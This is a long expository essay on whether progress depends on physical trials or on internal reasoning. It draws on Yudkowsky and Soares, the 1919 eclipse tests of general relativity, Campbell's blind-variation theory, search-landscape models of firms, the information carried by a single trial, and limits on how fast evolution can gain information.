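Sampling is sometimes more practical than exact calculation, even for someone who knows all the rules. To calculate her exact chance of winning a card game such as patience, a player might have to consider 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders of the pack. If she plays a thousand games and counts her wins, her estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure. She can play those games on a computer, so the example supports sampling rather than real-world trials. For a cake, a real trial works better than calculation because, as Taleb noted, nobody can design a dish from chemical equations.

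Ruthenis also grants that deliberate reasoning is slow, which makes it useless for coordinating one's muscles in a fight. He thinks this leads people to overrate practice. Human powers of abstract thought evolved recently, and he expects a reasoner with stronger ones to depend less on experience. His best evidence is that people have had some success in handling situations where a mistake is fatal, which nobody can learn to handle by trial and error.

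### Ways to save on trials

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for the results of experiments, just as a faster car shortens only the driving part of a shopping trip. But an online supplement to the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, lists six ways that more thought can reduce the wait.

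One way to avoid new trials is to find the answer in old data. An investigator found a cheaper recipe for a cake-mix producer this way, without baking another cake. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention robots that learn to move in simulation.

Another option is to run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test. Suppose the slow test is right 95 per cent of the time and each quick test only 60 per cent. A majority vote among about 65 quick tests is then as reliable as the slow test and takes no longer than a single quick one. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. The Google team could not have learned that diners in Mountain View wanted less sugar by baking more small batches in Pittsburgh, because those diners would not have tasted them.

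An experimenter can also combine several tests into one. The cake-mix experimenters baked eight cakes, each from a different recipe, and used every cake to measure the effect of every ingredient. Baking the basic recipe and the three single changes instead would have taken sixteen cakes to give equally precise estimates. The results of the combined test take more effort to untangle, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider worthwhile for anyone who thinks quickly.

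They also suggest looking for a faster, equally reliable test, or building equipment that runs the tests faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, for example, a researcher might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Designing that bacterium would probably take many trials of its own. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which by their account finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. They say that improved methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck once they work on it, but it is evidence for the value of better equipment as well as better thinking.

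The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The engineers could then launch without settling the question, though someone still had to observe the satellites in orbit to learn which clock was right. This approach also quickly gets harder as the number of open questions grows. A device that must work for ten possible answers to each of three questions may have to handle a thousand combinations.

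Most of these methods make trials faster or more informative without removing them. Only using old data and designing for several possible outcomes avoid a new test. Still, people think more when trials are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers experiment constantly and repair what breaks, while the builders of a space probe work out the details beforehand. The builders also give the probe general-purpose instruments, so that a new idea for an experiment doesn't require a new launch.

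### Einstein and the eclipse

The supplement's main historical example is general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, and that the 1919 eclipse photographs then agreed with it precisely. They add that the delay held up no real progress, because the theory was already clearly correct. The historical record supports some of this.

According to the theory, the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so stars near the Sun appear slightly out of place. Astronomers of the time could photograph those stars only during a total eclipse. The table gives the bending Einstein predicted at each date for light that grazes the Sun, in seconds of arc (1/3,600 of a degree). The table draws mainly on *Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980).

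| Date | Event | Predicted bending |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Einstein derives the bending from the equivalence principle | 0.83 |
| October 1912 | Rain in Brazil spoils an Argentine expedition | 0.83 |
| August 1914 | War and cloud defeat expeditions to Russia | 0.83 |
| November 1915 | Einstein completes general relativity | 1.7 |
| June 1918 | American astronomers take blurred photographs and never publish a result | 1.7 |
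| May 1919 | British expeditions photograph an eclipse from Brazil and the island of Príncipe | 1.7 |
| September 1922 | American astronomers take clear photographs in Australia | 1.7 |

The eight years are therefore counted from the 1911 prediction, which was about half the later one. The wait from the completed theory was only three and a half years. Michigan State University's *Gravitation bending of light* dates the doubled value to 18 November 1915, a week before Einstein published the final equations.

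This correction is the best evidence for reasoning in the episode. Einstein corrected a factor-of-two error before anyone had a usable photograph. But he had also made the error by reasoning, and a trial could have exposed it sooner. The Max Planck Society's *A solar eclipse sheds light on physics* remarks that successful measurements in 1914 would not have pleased him. If the sky over Brazil had been clear during the 1912 eclipse, observations there might have revealed the mistake three years before he found it.

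Einstein's confidence was a poor guide to whether he was right. In a March 1914 letter to his friend Michele Besso, published by the Einstein Papers Project, he wrote that he no longer doubted "the correctness of the whole system", whatever happened at the eclipse. He meant an earlier version of general relativity, which he replaced the following year. A chapter title in Renn, Schemmel and Wazeck's *In the Shadow of the Relativity Revolution* (2004) calls that version "erroneous".

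Einstein could have learned from old data that the earlier version of his theory was wrong. Mercury's orbit was already known to depart slightly from Newton's theory, and in 1913 he and Besso used the earlier version to calculate the discrepancy. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9*, the attempt to explain it succeeded only after his breakthrough in November 1915. Mercury thus helped to distinguish the right theory from the wrong one without any new observation, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. They are also right that this counts as a test even though the data were older than the theory. The order matters mainly when a theorist can adjust a theory to fit known facts, and general relativity had no adjustable parameter for Mercury's orbit. Earman and Glymour describe a rival law that did have one, and in 1922 G. Bertrand showed that this law could fit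 the orbit and also predict that starlight bends by 2.0 arcseconds.

The claim that the theory was already clearly correct is harder to accept. General relativity also predicts that sunlight reaching the Earth is slightly redder than light from the same kind of source on Earth. By early 1919, according to the Einstein Papers Project, specialists were nearly unanimous that their measurements contradicted this. The Project describes the evidence at that point as a tie, with Mercury's orbit supporting the theory and the red-shift measurements counting against it. Studying sunlight was the kind of faster test that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, since astronomers could do it many times a year without an eclipse. Yet it appeared to refute a theory that later tests confirmed. Einstein wrote in December 1919 that the whole theory would have to be abandoned if the red-shift did not exist.

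An attempt to reuse old eclipse photographs also failed. Erwin Freundlich, a Berlin astronomer who worked with Einstein, hoped that existing plates already showed the bending of starlight. Lick Observatory in California sent him copies, but few of the right stars appeared in suitable positions because astronomers had taken such photographs to study the Sun's outer atmosphere or to look for an unknown planet.

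The results of 1919 were less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. With improved constants, general relativity predicts 1.74 seconds and the half value becomes 0.87. The best telescope, at Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98. The one on Príncipe gave 1.61, from two photographs taken through cloud. Another telescope at Sobral took eighteen photographs that gave 0.86, almost exactly the half value. The astronomers discarded this result because they believed the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Earman and Glymour doubt that this justified rejecting it while keeping the Príncipe result, which came from worse images. If the mirror was to blame, averaging the eighteen photographs could not remove the error, because they all shared it.

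The best photographs did count heavily against the 1911 value, since 1.98 is more than six standard deviations above 0.87. Lick Observatory's 1922 expedition then clearly confirmed the later value. Earman and Glymour credit part of that success to the failure of 1918, because the Lick astronomers had learned how to make the measurement while struggling with their blurred plates.

Theorists did make progress while they waited. Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution of Einstein's equations within about two months of their publication. But British physicists mostly ignored the theory until the eclipse. Earman and Glymour found no article in a British journal before 1919 that applied or extended it, except those by the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter. The lack of a test was only part of the reason, because the war had also interrupted the supply of German journals.

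Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day by checking clocks on satellites, instead of waiting for an eclipse. But that test would have needed rockets, which engineers developed through decades of trials.

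## The view that thinking is trial and error on a model

Engineers' thinking about rockets depended on what they had learned from earlier rockets. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all knowledge depends on earlier trials in this way. In his view, thinking is itself trial and error, carried out on an internal model built from earlier trials.

### Blind variation and selective retention

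Campbell set out the theory in a 1960 article, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. The process he describes requires a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the selected ones. In natural selection, these are mutation, survival and inheritance. In thinking, a person has ideas, judges them and remembers the good ones.

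Campbell called variations "blind" but never required them to be random, as Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*. One of Campbell's examples is a ship's radar beam, which sweeps the horizon in a fixed order. The sweep is blind because the beam's direction doesn't depend on where the other ships are.

Radar also illustrates Campbell's account of shortcuts. A ship in fog could locate rocks by running into them, but a radar echo rules out the same course earlier and without damage. Campbell called such a shortcut a vicarious selector, meaning a stand-in for the environment. Perception, memory and theory are all vicarious selectors. An animal can avoid a cliff it sees or a dead end it remembers, and an engineer can use a theory of loads to reject a bridge design on paper.

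Campbell claimed that blind variation and selection produced these shortcuts, whether through evolution, an animal's own attempts or the work of scientists. He also claimed that each shortcut still contains trial and error of its own, as the radar does when it tries every direction. This second claim is too strong if it covers all thinking. A pupil who solves linear equations by the schoolbook method gets the answer without comparing any candidates. Campbell could reply that somebody once found the method by trial, but that only supports his first claim.

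### Hypotheses that die in our stead

The philosopher Karl Popper, whose ideas were close to Campbell's, wrote that scientists criticise their false theories and try to "let them die in their stead", whereas a believer perishes with his false beliefs.

Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, developed this idea into a hierarchy of creatures in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Suppose that an unfamiliar berry is poisonous. Darwinian creatures have fixed habits, so those that eat such berries die and those that avoid them leave more offspring. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat the ones that brought a reward. If they survive the first berry, they can learn from the stomach ache. Popperian creatures try the action on an internal model first, and may reject the berry without touching it. Dennett added a fourth kind of creature that also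 thinks with tools other people made, such as words, and can therefore act on a warning.

A Popperian creature still needs a model that predicts harm from the berry. Unless somebody warns it, that model has to come from ancestors that died or from its own past illness, and it will be only as good as those trials were. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Where there are street lamps, the same rule takes them inland. Selection could not correct the rule for lamps, because the turtles' ancestors never encountered any.

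Simulations give some support to the idea that earlier trials can prepare a learner. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes artificial neural networks that underwent both simulated natural selection and ordinary learning. Selection alone did about as well as an unoptimised baseline. But the resulting networks quickly reached optimal performance with further training, so selection seems to have improved their ability to learn. Ackley (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, found that evolution and learning could help each other in a simulated population. One reason is the Baldwin effect, in which creatures that can learn survive despite imperfect instincts, giving selection time to improve them.

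Even if Campbell is right that knowledge depends on past trial and error, solving the next problem may take very few new trials. A cook can learn a good theory of baking without repeating the generations of failed cakes that produced it. The dispute about intelligence is mainly over how many more trials are necessary.

### Whether human ideas are blind

Critics of Campbell object that knowledge guides people's ideas. Cooks don't consider adding soap to hummus, for example. Campbell answered that this guidance itself came from earlier selection, and that anyone who goes beyond what they already know has to do so blindly. If they could tell which direction was right, they would already have the knowledge they were looking for. He later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", but the new word never caught on.

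The answer protects Campbell's theory by limiting its scope. If all guidance counts as old knowledge, whatever remains is blind by definition, so no observation of a person thinking could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask how far old knowledge narrows the set of candidates.

Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has defended the theory most often, tried to make blindness a matter of degree. In Simonton (2013), *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, he describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the initial probability that the person produces the idea. The second, u, is how useful it finally proves, and the third, v, is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. His 2022 article defines an idea's sightedness and creativity as

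s = puv and c = (1 − p)u(1 − v).

An unlikely but useful idea that began as an informed hunch might have p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, which gives it a creativity of 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045. The cook, by contrast, had worked out from five cakes that shortening and egg powder clash. If she was then 80 per cent likely to think of the best recipe (p = 0.8), was fairly confident in it (v = 0.6), and found it as useful as a recipe could be (u = 1), her idea has a creativity of 0.08 and a sightedness of 0.48.

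Simonton's conclusion that creative ideas must be largely blind follows from his definitions, because raising p or v raises sightedness and lowers creativity for any useful idea. He regards it as a strength that the theory is a corollary of the definition of creativity, but this also means that no study of how people think can confirm or refute the conclusion. The conclusion also applies only to creative solutions, and a solution can be good without being creative.

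The formula for sightedness has another odd result. If the cook knows that soap will ruin the hummus, then u = 0, so the idea's sightedness is zero even though she judged it perfectly. Yet rejecting bad ideas without trying them is one of the main benefits of internal search.

An earlier version of the theory was easier to test. Simonton applied it to finished works, which are easier to observe than single thoughts, and predicted that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed would not depend on how many they produced. Several studies challenged this "equal-odds" rule. Simonton now says he distorted Campbell's theory by moving from thoughts to finished works and by treating "blind" as "random". The present version avoids those criticisms but makes fewer predictions that could turn out wrong.

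Gabora (2013) objects to the selection half of the theory instead. Simonton had used Picasso's sketches for his painting *Guernica* as a case study. Gabora replies that each sketch changed the criteria by which Picasso judged the next one, so he was not selecting among rival sketches in the way that natural selection acts on animals of the same generation. This is a good objection to a close parallel with natural selection, but a weaker one to the broader claim that people propose something, evaluate it and try again. The cake-mix producer also changed criteria, from taste alone to taste and cost, and still had to choose among recipes.

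### Slow tests and fast search

If thinking depends on a model that may be wrong, something has to correct the model. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels that do this together. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it tests what ultimately matters, such as survival, profit or winning. The inner level learns or plans quickly, using a substitute measure that may be misleading. The outer level's tests remove methods in the inner level that have gone wrong.

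An outer test by itself provides very little information. Branwen gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That feedback is at most one bit for millions of decisions, so the owner can't tell which of them caused the result. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

Game-playing programs can learn from far fewer games when they make better use of feedback. Branwen quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a neural network that learned the video game Pong. After playing 100 games of 200 decisions each and winning perhaps 12, the program makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and the other 17,600 less likely. This discourages some good moves from lost games, but the errors average out over many games. The program needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent. Even this crude method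 typically needs three to ten times fewer games than an evolutionary method that uses only final scores.

A program with an internal model can save far more attempts. PILCO learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, it can succeed within about ten attempts, while methods without a model may still struggle after 10,000. But it needs so much computation that, according to Branwen, it can't run on problems much more complex than this one.

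The two levels work well together, as a small calculation shows. In the earlier example, a design works only if twenty yes-or-no choices are all right, and a searcher with no other guide needs about half a million trials to find it. Suppose she now has an internal model that evaluates each choice separately but is wrong about one of the twenty, and she doesn't know which. She follows the model, finds that the design fails, and then reverses one choice at a time. She will need about 12 outer tests on average, including the first failure. If the model is wrong about two choices, she needs about 117, and if it is wrong about five, about 14,000. A mostly correct model therefore eliminates nearly all the trials, but she still needs outer tests to discover that her design is faulty.

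DeepMind used both levels to train a population of 30 programs to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake. Within each match, a program learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Because points came often, the program could learn quickly, but it could also collect many points and still lose. So after each set of matches, the researchers replaced programs that won less with altered copies of programs that won more. This outer selection also changed how many points each event was worth to each program.

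Branwen applies the same idea to markets, Hayek's subject, and calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine" because it compares offers that somebody must first think of. Most firms come up with their offers by planning and command. A retailer may set prices with an algorithm and a taxi company may send its drivers where it forecasts demand, but either will eventually go bankrupt if its plans keep losing money. So competition is an outer test of the plans people make inside firms.

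But these tests are weaker than natural selection because companies can't copy themselves. A bacterium passes on nearly all of what made it successful, whereas a new division of a successful company may share little with its parent. Bankruptcy eliminates some bad methods without reliably spreading good ones. Branwen thinks this is why large differences in efficiency between firms persist. Most of a firm's improvement then has to come from people thinking and experimenting inside it.

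### Searching a rugged landscape

Gavetti and Levinthal built a formal model of how thinking and experience combine. Their simulated firms search a landscape where each location is a candidate solution and the height there is its quality. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* traces the landscape image to the biologist Sewall Wright in 1932 and the version used in this research to another biologist, Stuart Kauffman.

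In Kauffman's version a candidate consists of N choices, each with two options, so there are 2ᴺ candidates. The contribution of each choice depends on that choice and on K others. The quality of the candidate is the average contribution,

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N,

where the computer draws each possible value of f at random, usually between 0 and 1. If K is 0, the choices don't affect one another, and a searcher who keeps every single change that helps will reach the best candidate. If K is larger, the landscape is rugged. It has several peaks, meaning candidates that no single change can improve, and a searcher may get stuck on a low one. When every choice depends on all the others, a candidate has one chance in N + 1 of beating its N neighbours. With ten choices there are then about 93 peaks on average among the 1,024 candidates.

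The cake mix is a landscape with N = 3. K is at least 1, because the effect of shortening depends on the amount of egg powder. If the panel's scores are exact, two of the eight recipes are peaks. One is the best recipe, which has a lot of flour and egg powder but little shortening and scored 5.90. The other has a lot of flour and shortening but little egg powder and scored 5.20. From this second peak, reducing the flour lowers the score to 4.74, reducing the shortening lowers it to 3.66, and adding egg powder lowers it to 4.86.

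Gavetti and Levinthal model learning from experience as changing one choice at a time. A cook who does this starts with a random recipe, changes an ingredient picked at random, and keeps the change if the cake improves. Across all eight starting recipes, she ends at the best recipe half the time and at the 5.20 recipe the other half.

They model thought as a map with fewer dimensions than the real landscape. The map covers only some of the choices and averages over the rest. Suppose the cook's map covers only egg powder. The four recipes with a lot of it average 5.1 and the four with little average 4.3, so she starts with a lot and chooses the amounts of the other two ingredients at random. Once she starts baking, she either lets the amount of egg powder change like that of any other ingredient or keeps it fixed. The table gives the results for each one-ingredient map.

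| Ingredient on the map | Average score of first cake | Chance of ending at the best recipe if she may change everything | Chance if she keeps to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Flour | 4.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Egg powder | 5.1 | 75% | 100% |
| Shortening | 4.8 | 25% | 0% |

The egg-powder map omits two of the three ingredients and can't predict any single cake accurately. It still gives the cook a better first cake, and if she keeps to it, her trials always lead to the best recipe, because only one peak has a lot of egg powder. The shortening map is just as simple, is also correct on average, and improves the first cake a little. But it calls for a lot of shortening, and if she keeps to it, she always ends at the lower peak.

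On Gavetti and Levinthal's larger landscapes, crude maps guided the start of a search and usefully limited the direction of later trials. When they added competitive selection, firms that searched with a map tended to dominate. However, these firms were simulated, and their maps were accurate averages of the landscape. Real managers' maps may be simply wrong, which would make thought look less useful.

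The value of a map also depends on how rugged the landscape is. Suppose a map covers three of ten choices. Random candidates have an average quality of 0.50. Starting from the map's best region raises this average to 0.55 if the choices don't interact, but only to about 0.51 if every choice interacts with every other. In the second case, each region contains 128 unrelated candidates, so the regions' averages are nearly equal. Simplified thinking is therefore most useful where good candidates resemble one another.

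A searcher can also replace the map. Suppose the cook has reached 5.20 using the shortening map. If she switches to the egg-powder map, adding egg powder lowers the score to 4.86, but then reducing the shortening raises it to 5.90. By using the new map, she has noticed something she had neglected. If she makes the opposite switch after reaching 5.90, adding shortening lowers the score to 4.86, and her later trials raise it only to 5.20. She has lost what she gained by baking, and the new map gives her no reason to go back.

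Gavetti and Levinthal found that changing the map let firms adapt, but could also destroy tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they had built up under the old map. In their simulations, firms that changed maps did much worse than firms that kept theirs.

### Choosing what to represent

In Gavetti and Levinthal's model no map is systematically better than another, so a firm has little to gain by looking for a better one. Csaszar and Levinthal (2016), in *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, removed this restriction. They start from psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 suggestion that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it. The managers in their model know about all the choices but consider only some of the results that affect profit. For example, a cake producer might consider taste and shelf life but ignore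 cost.

Some results affect profit more than others. If the most important has a weight of 0.5, the next has 0.25 and the third 0.125. At each step, the manager either changes one choice and judges the change by the results she currently considers, or swaps one of those results for another. She does all this in thought, and learns the real profit only when the product goes on sale. Csaszar and Levinthal ran 50,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

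How often a manager should reconsider what matters depends on how long she has to think. In one typical case, when the search lasted fewer than about 30 steps, managers who spent 90 per cent of their steps on choices did better than those who divided their steps equally between making choices and reconsidering what matters. A manager who decides at the ninth of ten steps that speed matters more than safety has one step left to redesign the car, which will probably excel at neither. In longer searches the equal division did better, but after more than 1,000 steps the two groups did about equally well.

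Managers who only reconsidered what mattered, and never changed a choice, were worse at identifying the most important results than those who did both, because they judged every result on a single design, which gave them little information. Reconsidering what mattered helped more when choices interacted strongly. A peak on one map is probably not a peak on another, so a new map can free a search that is stuck, as it did for the cook who left the 5.20 recipe.

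This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that firms did better to keep their maps, but two differences between the models probably explain much of the conflict. Csaszar and Levinthal's managers had better maps to find, and they looked for them before launching anything, so a bad change of mind wasted thought but did not damage an existing product. Gavetti and Levinthal's firms changed maps after experience had improved what they were doing, so they had more to lose by rethinking.

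Csaszar and Levinthal also found that a more accurate map sometimes led to worse performance. The cake example suggests one way this can happen. A cook who has all eight scores on paper but compares only recipes that differ by one ingredient still gets stuck half the time, while the cook who knows only about egg powder and relies only on that always succeeds. A limited search can get stuck in the extra detail of a fuller map, although anyone able to compare all the recipes would do best with the full map.

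When a problem is new, a searcher also needs to find a model of it. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005), in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, propose that managers use analogy. They pick out the features that seem most important, recall another business with similar features, and start a local search from the broad policies that worked there. Farjoun (2008) reports that this works particularly well when managers identify the features that actually distinguish their industry. Analogy lets managers reuse the results of another business's trials, but the resemblance may be superficial.

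Later models also consider how searchers revise their beliefs. *Cautious Exploitation* compares updating beliefs in response to results with deliberate exploration. Updating did more to help searchers discover new alternatives and stay with good ones. Deliberate exploration kept its usual advantage when the hard part was finding a promising candidate whose merit would then be obvious, as with a rare blockbuster drug in Taleb's account of unequal payoffs.

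Many models of exploration assume that a searcher can try any option at any time, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) instead let searchers move only to options close to their current one. This changed the usual predictions, especially where neighbouring options differ greatly in quality. If the cook at 5.20 can change only one ingredient at a time, the best recipe is two changes away, and her next cake will be worse whichever change she makes first.

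## What a trial can tell and what computation can tell

A cake that comes out worse than the last one still rules out some ideas about the recipe. Mathematics limits how much a searcher can learn from one result and how much she can work out without it. These limits settle part of the dispute between trial and error and internal search.

### The information in one trial

Suppose a trial can only pass or fail, and the searcher believes beforehand that it will pass with probability p. On average, the result then carries

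H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The largest possible value is one bit, when p is 1/2. A result that the searcher could almost have predicted carries much less.

A lock with 20 on-off switches might open at only one of its 1,048,576 settings. If it simply stays shut at every other setting, like the earlier design that works only when all twenty choices are right, a locksmith needs about 524,000 trials on average to open it, and the first trial gives her only about 0.00002 bits of information. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, she can open the lock in only 20 tests with no more skill, because each test gives her one bit.

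A trial with more than two possible results can give more than one bit of information. If a lock had 20 two-position switches and a light came on beside each correct one, the first trial would give 20 bits and the second would open the lock. If a display showed only the number of correct switches, the first trial would give about 3.2 bits. For the same reason, a panel's score for a cake is more useful than a verdict of good or bad.

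Thinking helps with the silent lock only if the locksmith knows something about the setting. If she learns that exactly three switches are on, she can calculate that 1,140 settings remain, and she will need about 570 trials on average. But she could not have worked out that three switches are on just by thinking about the lock.

The choice of test can matter as much as the feedback. Suppose a researcher has a million equally likely hypotheses, of which exactly one is true. If she tests them one by one, she needs about 500,000 trials on average. If she can always find a test that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses whether it passes or fails, 20 trials are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. She needs more trials on average if the tests split the hypotheses less evenly.

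| How a test divides the remaining hypotheses | Bits per result | Trials needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 20 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 | about 43 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.08 | about 250 |
| One against all the rest | almost none at first | about 500,000 |

A search also takes more tests when the results are unreliable. If each result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, it carries at most 0.53 bits, so even a researcher with perfectly balanced tests will need at least about 38 of them.

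To find a balanced test, the researcher has to compute what each hypothesis predicts. That means a million predictions for the first test, half a million for the second, and about two million in total. If she compares a thousand possible tests at every step, she makes about two billion predictions to save almost 500,000 trials. This is worthwhile if a prediction is a quick calculation and a trial takes a week. The earlier calculation of the best of n candidates left out this benefit because it assumed that one result gives no guidance about the next.

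Some problems have no balanced tests. Each trial on the silent lock separates one setting from all the rest, however long the locksmith thinks. The structure of the feedback and the choice of test therefore matter more than whether a searcher mainly acts or thinks.

### Speed limits on evolution

In natural selection nobody chooses the tests, and the only feedback on an organism is how many offspring it leaves. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky calculated how slowly a single improvement spreads. A mutation whose carriers have 3 per cent more children still has about a 94 per cent chance of dying out. If it survives, the average number of generations it needs to reach the whole population is

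2 ln(N)/s,

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 100,000, this gives 768 generations.

Improvements that depend on one another take even longer. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5 per cent advantage only to animals that already have the first, and one animal in a hundred has it. The second mutation's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. It usually won't spread until the first mutation is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

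His figures describe the delay for one mutation, but many mutations can spread at the same time. To find an upper limit on the speed of the whole process, biologists have tried to count the bits of information that selection adds to a species in each generation. The geneticist Motoo Kimura did so in 1961, and R. P. Worden proposed a strict limit in 1995. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has kept one child in eight, which amounts to three bits. On Worden's account, the entire species can gain no more than that in a generation, however many families it contains, and it typically gains a small fraction of a bit.

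Yudkowsky built on this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He assumed that mammals undergo about one bit of selection per generation, that copying errors change one in every 100 million letters of DNA, and that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. He concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. But a simulation he wrote to check the argument gave a different result, and he added a note asking readers not to cite the calculation.

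According to a summary of the dispute on LessWrong, the mistake was to overlook that one death can remove many mutations. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so some offspring inherit more harmful mutations than others. If animals carry 10,000 such mutations on average, the number typically varies by about 100 either way. When the half of the population with more mutations fails to breed, the average falls by about 80, though selection has supplied only one bit of information by Worden's measure.

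The physicist David MacKay found that recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents, has a similar advantage for gaining information. In his model, mutation alone adds at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, a population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is on the order of 10,000 bits. However, MacKay assumed that each gene contributes separately to fitness. Where genes work only in particular combinations, recombination can break up the good ones.

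Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. The gain per generation is at most

kNC,

where N is the population size and C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. The limits of Kimura and Worden correspond to C alone.

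The factor N makes a large difference, but a population can approach the higher rate only if selection on each gene is weak. If only the carriers of one new gene can breed, the gene takes over in a single generation, but the population gains only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection on many genes changes the frequency of each gene more slowly but gains far more information per unit of C. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits of information, although selection hardly changed the frequency of any single gene and C was only 0.0012.

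They also give an example closer to human evolution, in which a population of 10,000 with a C of 0.03 can gain at most 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Even the maximum rate is only 0.06 bits per organism. Worden's limit in effect counted a whole generation as one trial, even though each organism is a trial.

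Yudkowsky's calculation failed, but he can still say that natural selection is slow. He points out that biologists don't see species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and a high upper bound doesn't show that any species comes near it.

### Searching many dimensions

Blind trials also become less efficient as the number of settings grows. Suppose a candidate is good only if every setting is in the right tenth of its range. Purely random search will take about 10 trials to find a good candidate if there is one setting, 1,000 if there are three, and 10 billion if there are ten.

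A searcher who builds on partial successes does much better. Suppose she is on a perfectly smooth, round hill, where quality falls with the square of the distance from the top. She changes all d settings slightly at random and keeps the new candidate if it is better. In many dimensions, most random steps go largely sideways, so even with the best step size, each trial cuts her remaining distance from the top by a fraction of only about 0.2/d. Halving the distance takes about 34 trials with ten settings and about 3,400 with a thousand.

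If she knows that the hill is round, she can instead measure its height at d + 2 suitable points, where d is the number of settings, and calculate exactly where the top is. That takes 12 trials for ten settings and 1,002 for a thousand. Knowing the shape saves many trials, but real problems seldom have such a simple shape, and on a rugged landscape the same calculation could give the wrong location.

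Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, searched for computer programs that would behave in particular complex ways. He reports in *A New Kind of Science* that he never found them by gradual improvement, even with techniques inspired by biology, and each time went back to trying every program in turn or picking programs at random. He infers that natural selection can optimise only fairly simple features. His own failures are limited evidence for such a general claim, but they fit the example of the silent lock, since a nearly correct program may behave no more like the target than any other.

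### What can evolve

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted a theory that would separate mechanisms that can evolve from those that are too complex to evolve. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) connects evolution to the mathematical theory of learning. In his model, an organism follows a rule that determines how it responds to its conditions. For example, the ideal rule might be to make an enzyme when food is present and the temperature is high. An organism's performance depends on how often its rule agrees with the ideal one across the conditions it encounters.

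The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) defines an evolutionary algorithm by a class of possible rules and a random procedure that mutates one rule into another. Selection then favours mutants that perform better. A class of ideal rules counts as evolvable if this process can get close to any of them using numbers of generations and organisms that grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

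Valiant proved that a learner using only statistical queries can learn everything that is evolvable in this sense. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) explains that such a learner can ask for averages, such as how often the right response is "yes" when the temperature is high. The answers may be slightly wrong, and the learner never sees an individual case. Natural selection has a similar limitation, because an organism's fitness sums up its responses to many situations.

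Some rules are easy to learn from individual cases but very hard to learn from averages. Suppose a lamp is connected to a hidden subset of 20 switches, and lights up when an odd number of the switches in that subset are on. There are 1,048,576 possible subsets. Someone who sees how the lamp responds to individual settings can treat each response as an equation, and can usually solve for the subset after about 22 random examples. But a guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp correctly for exactly half of all settings, so a nearly correct guess scores no higher than a completely wrong one. Such rules are called parity functions, and the number of statistical queries needed to learn them grows exponentially with the number of switches.

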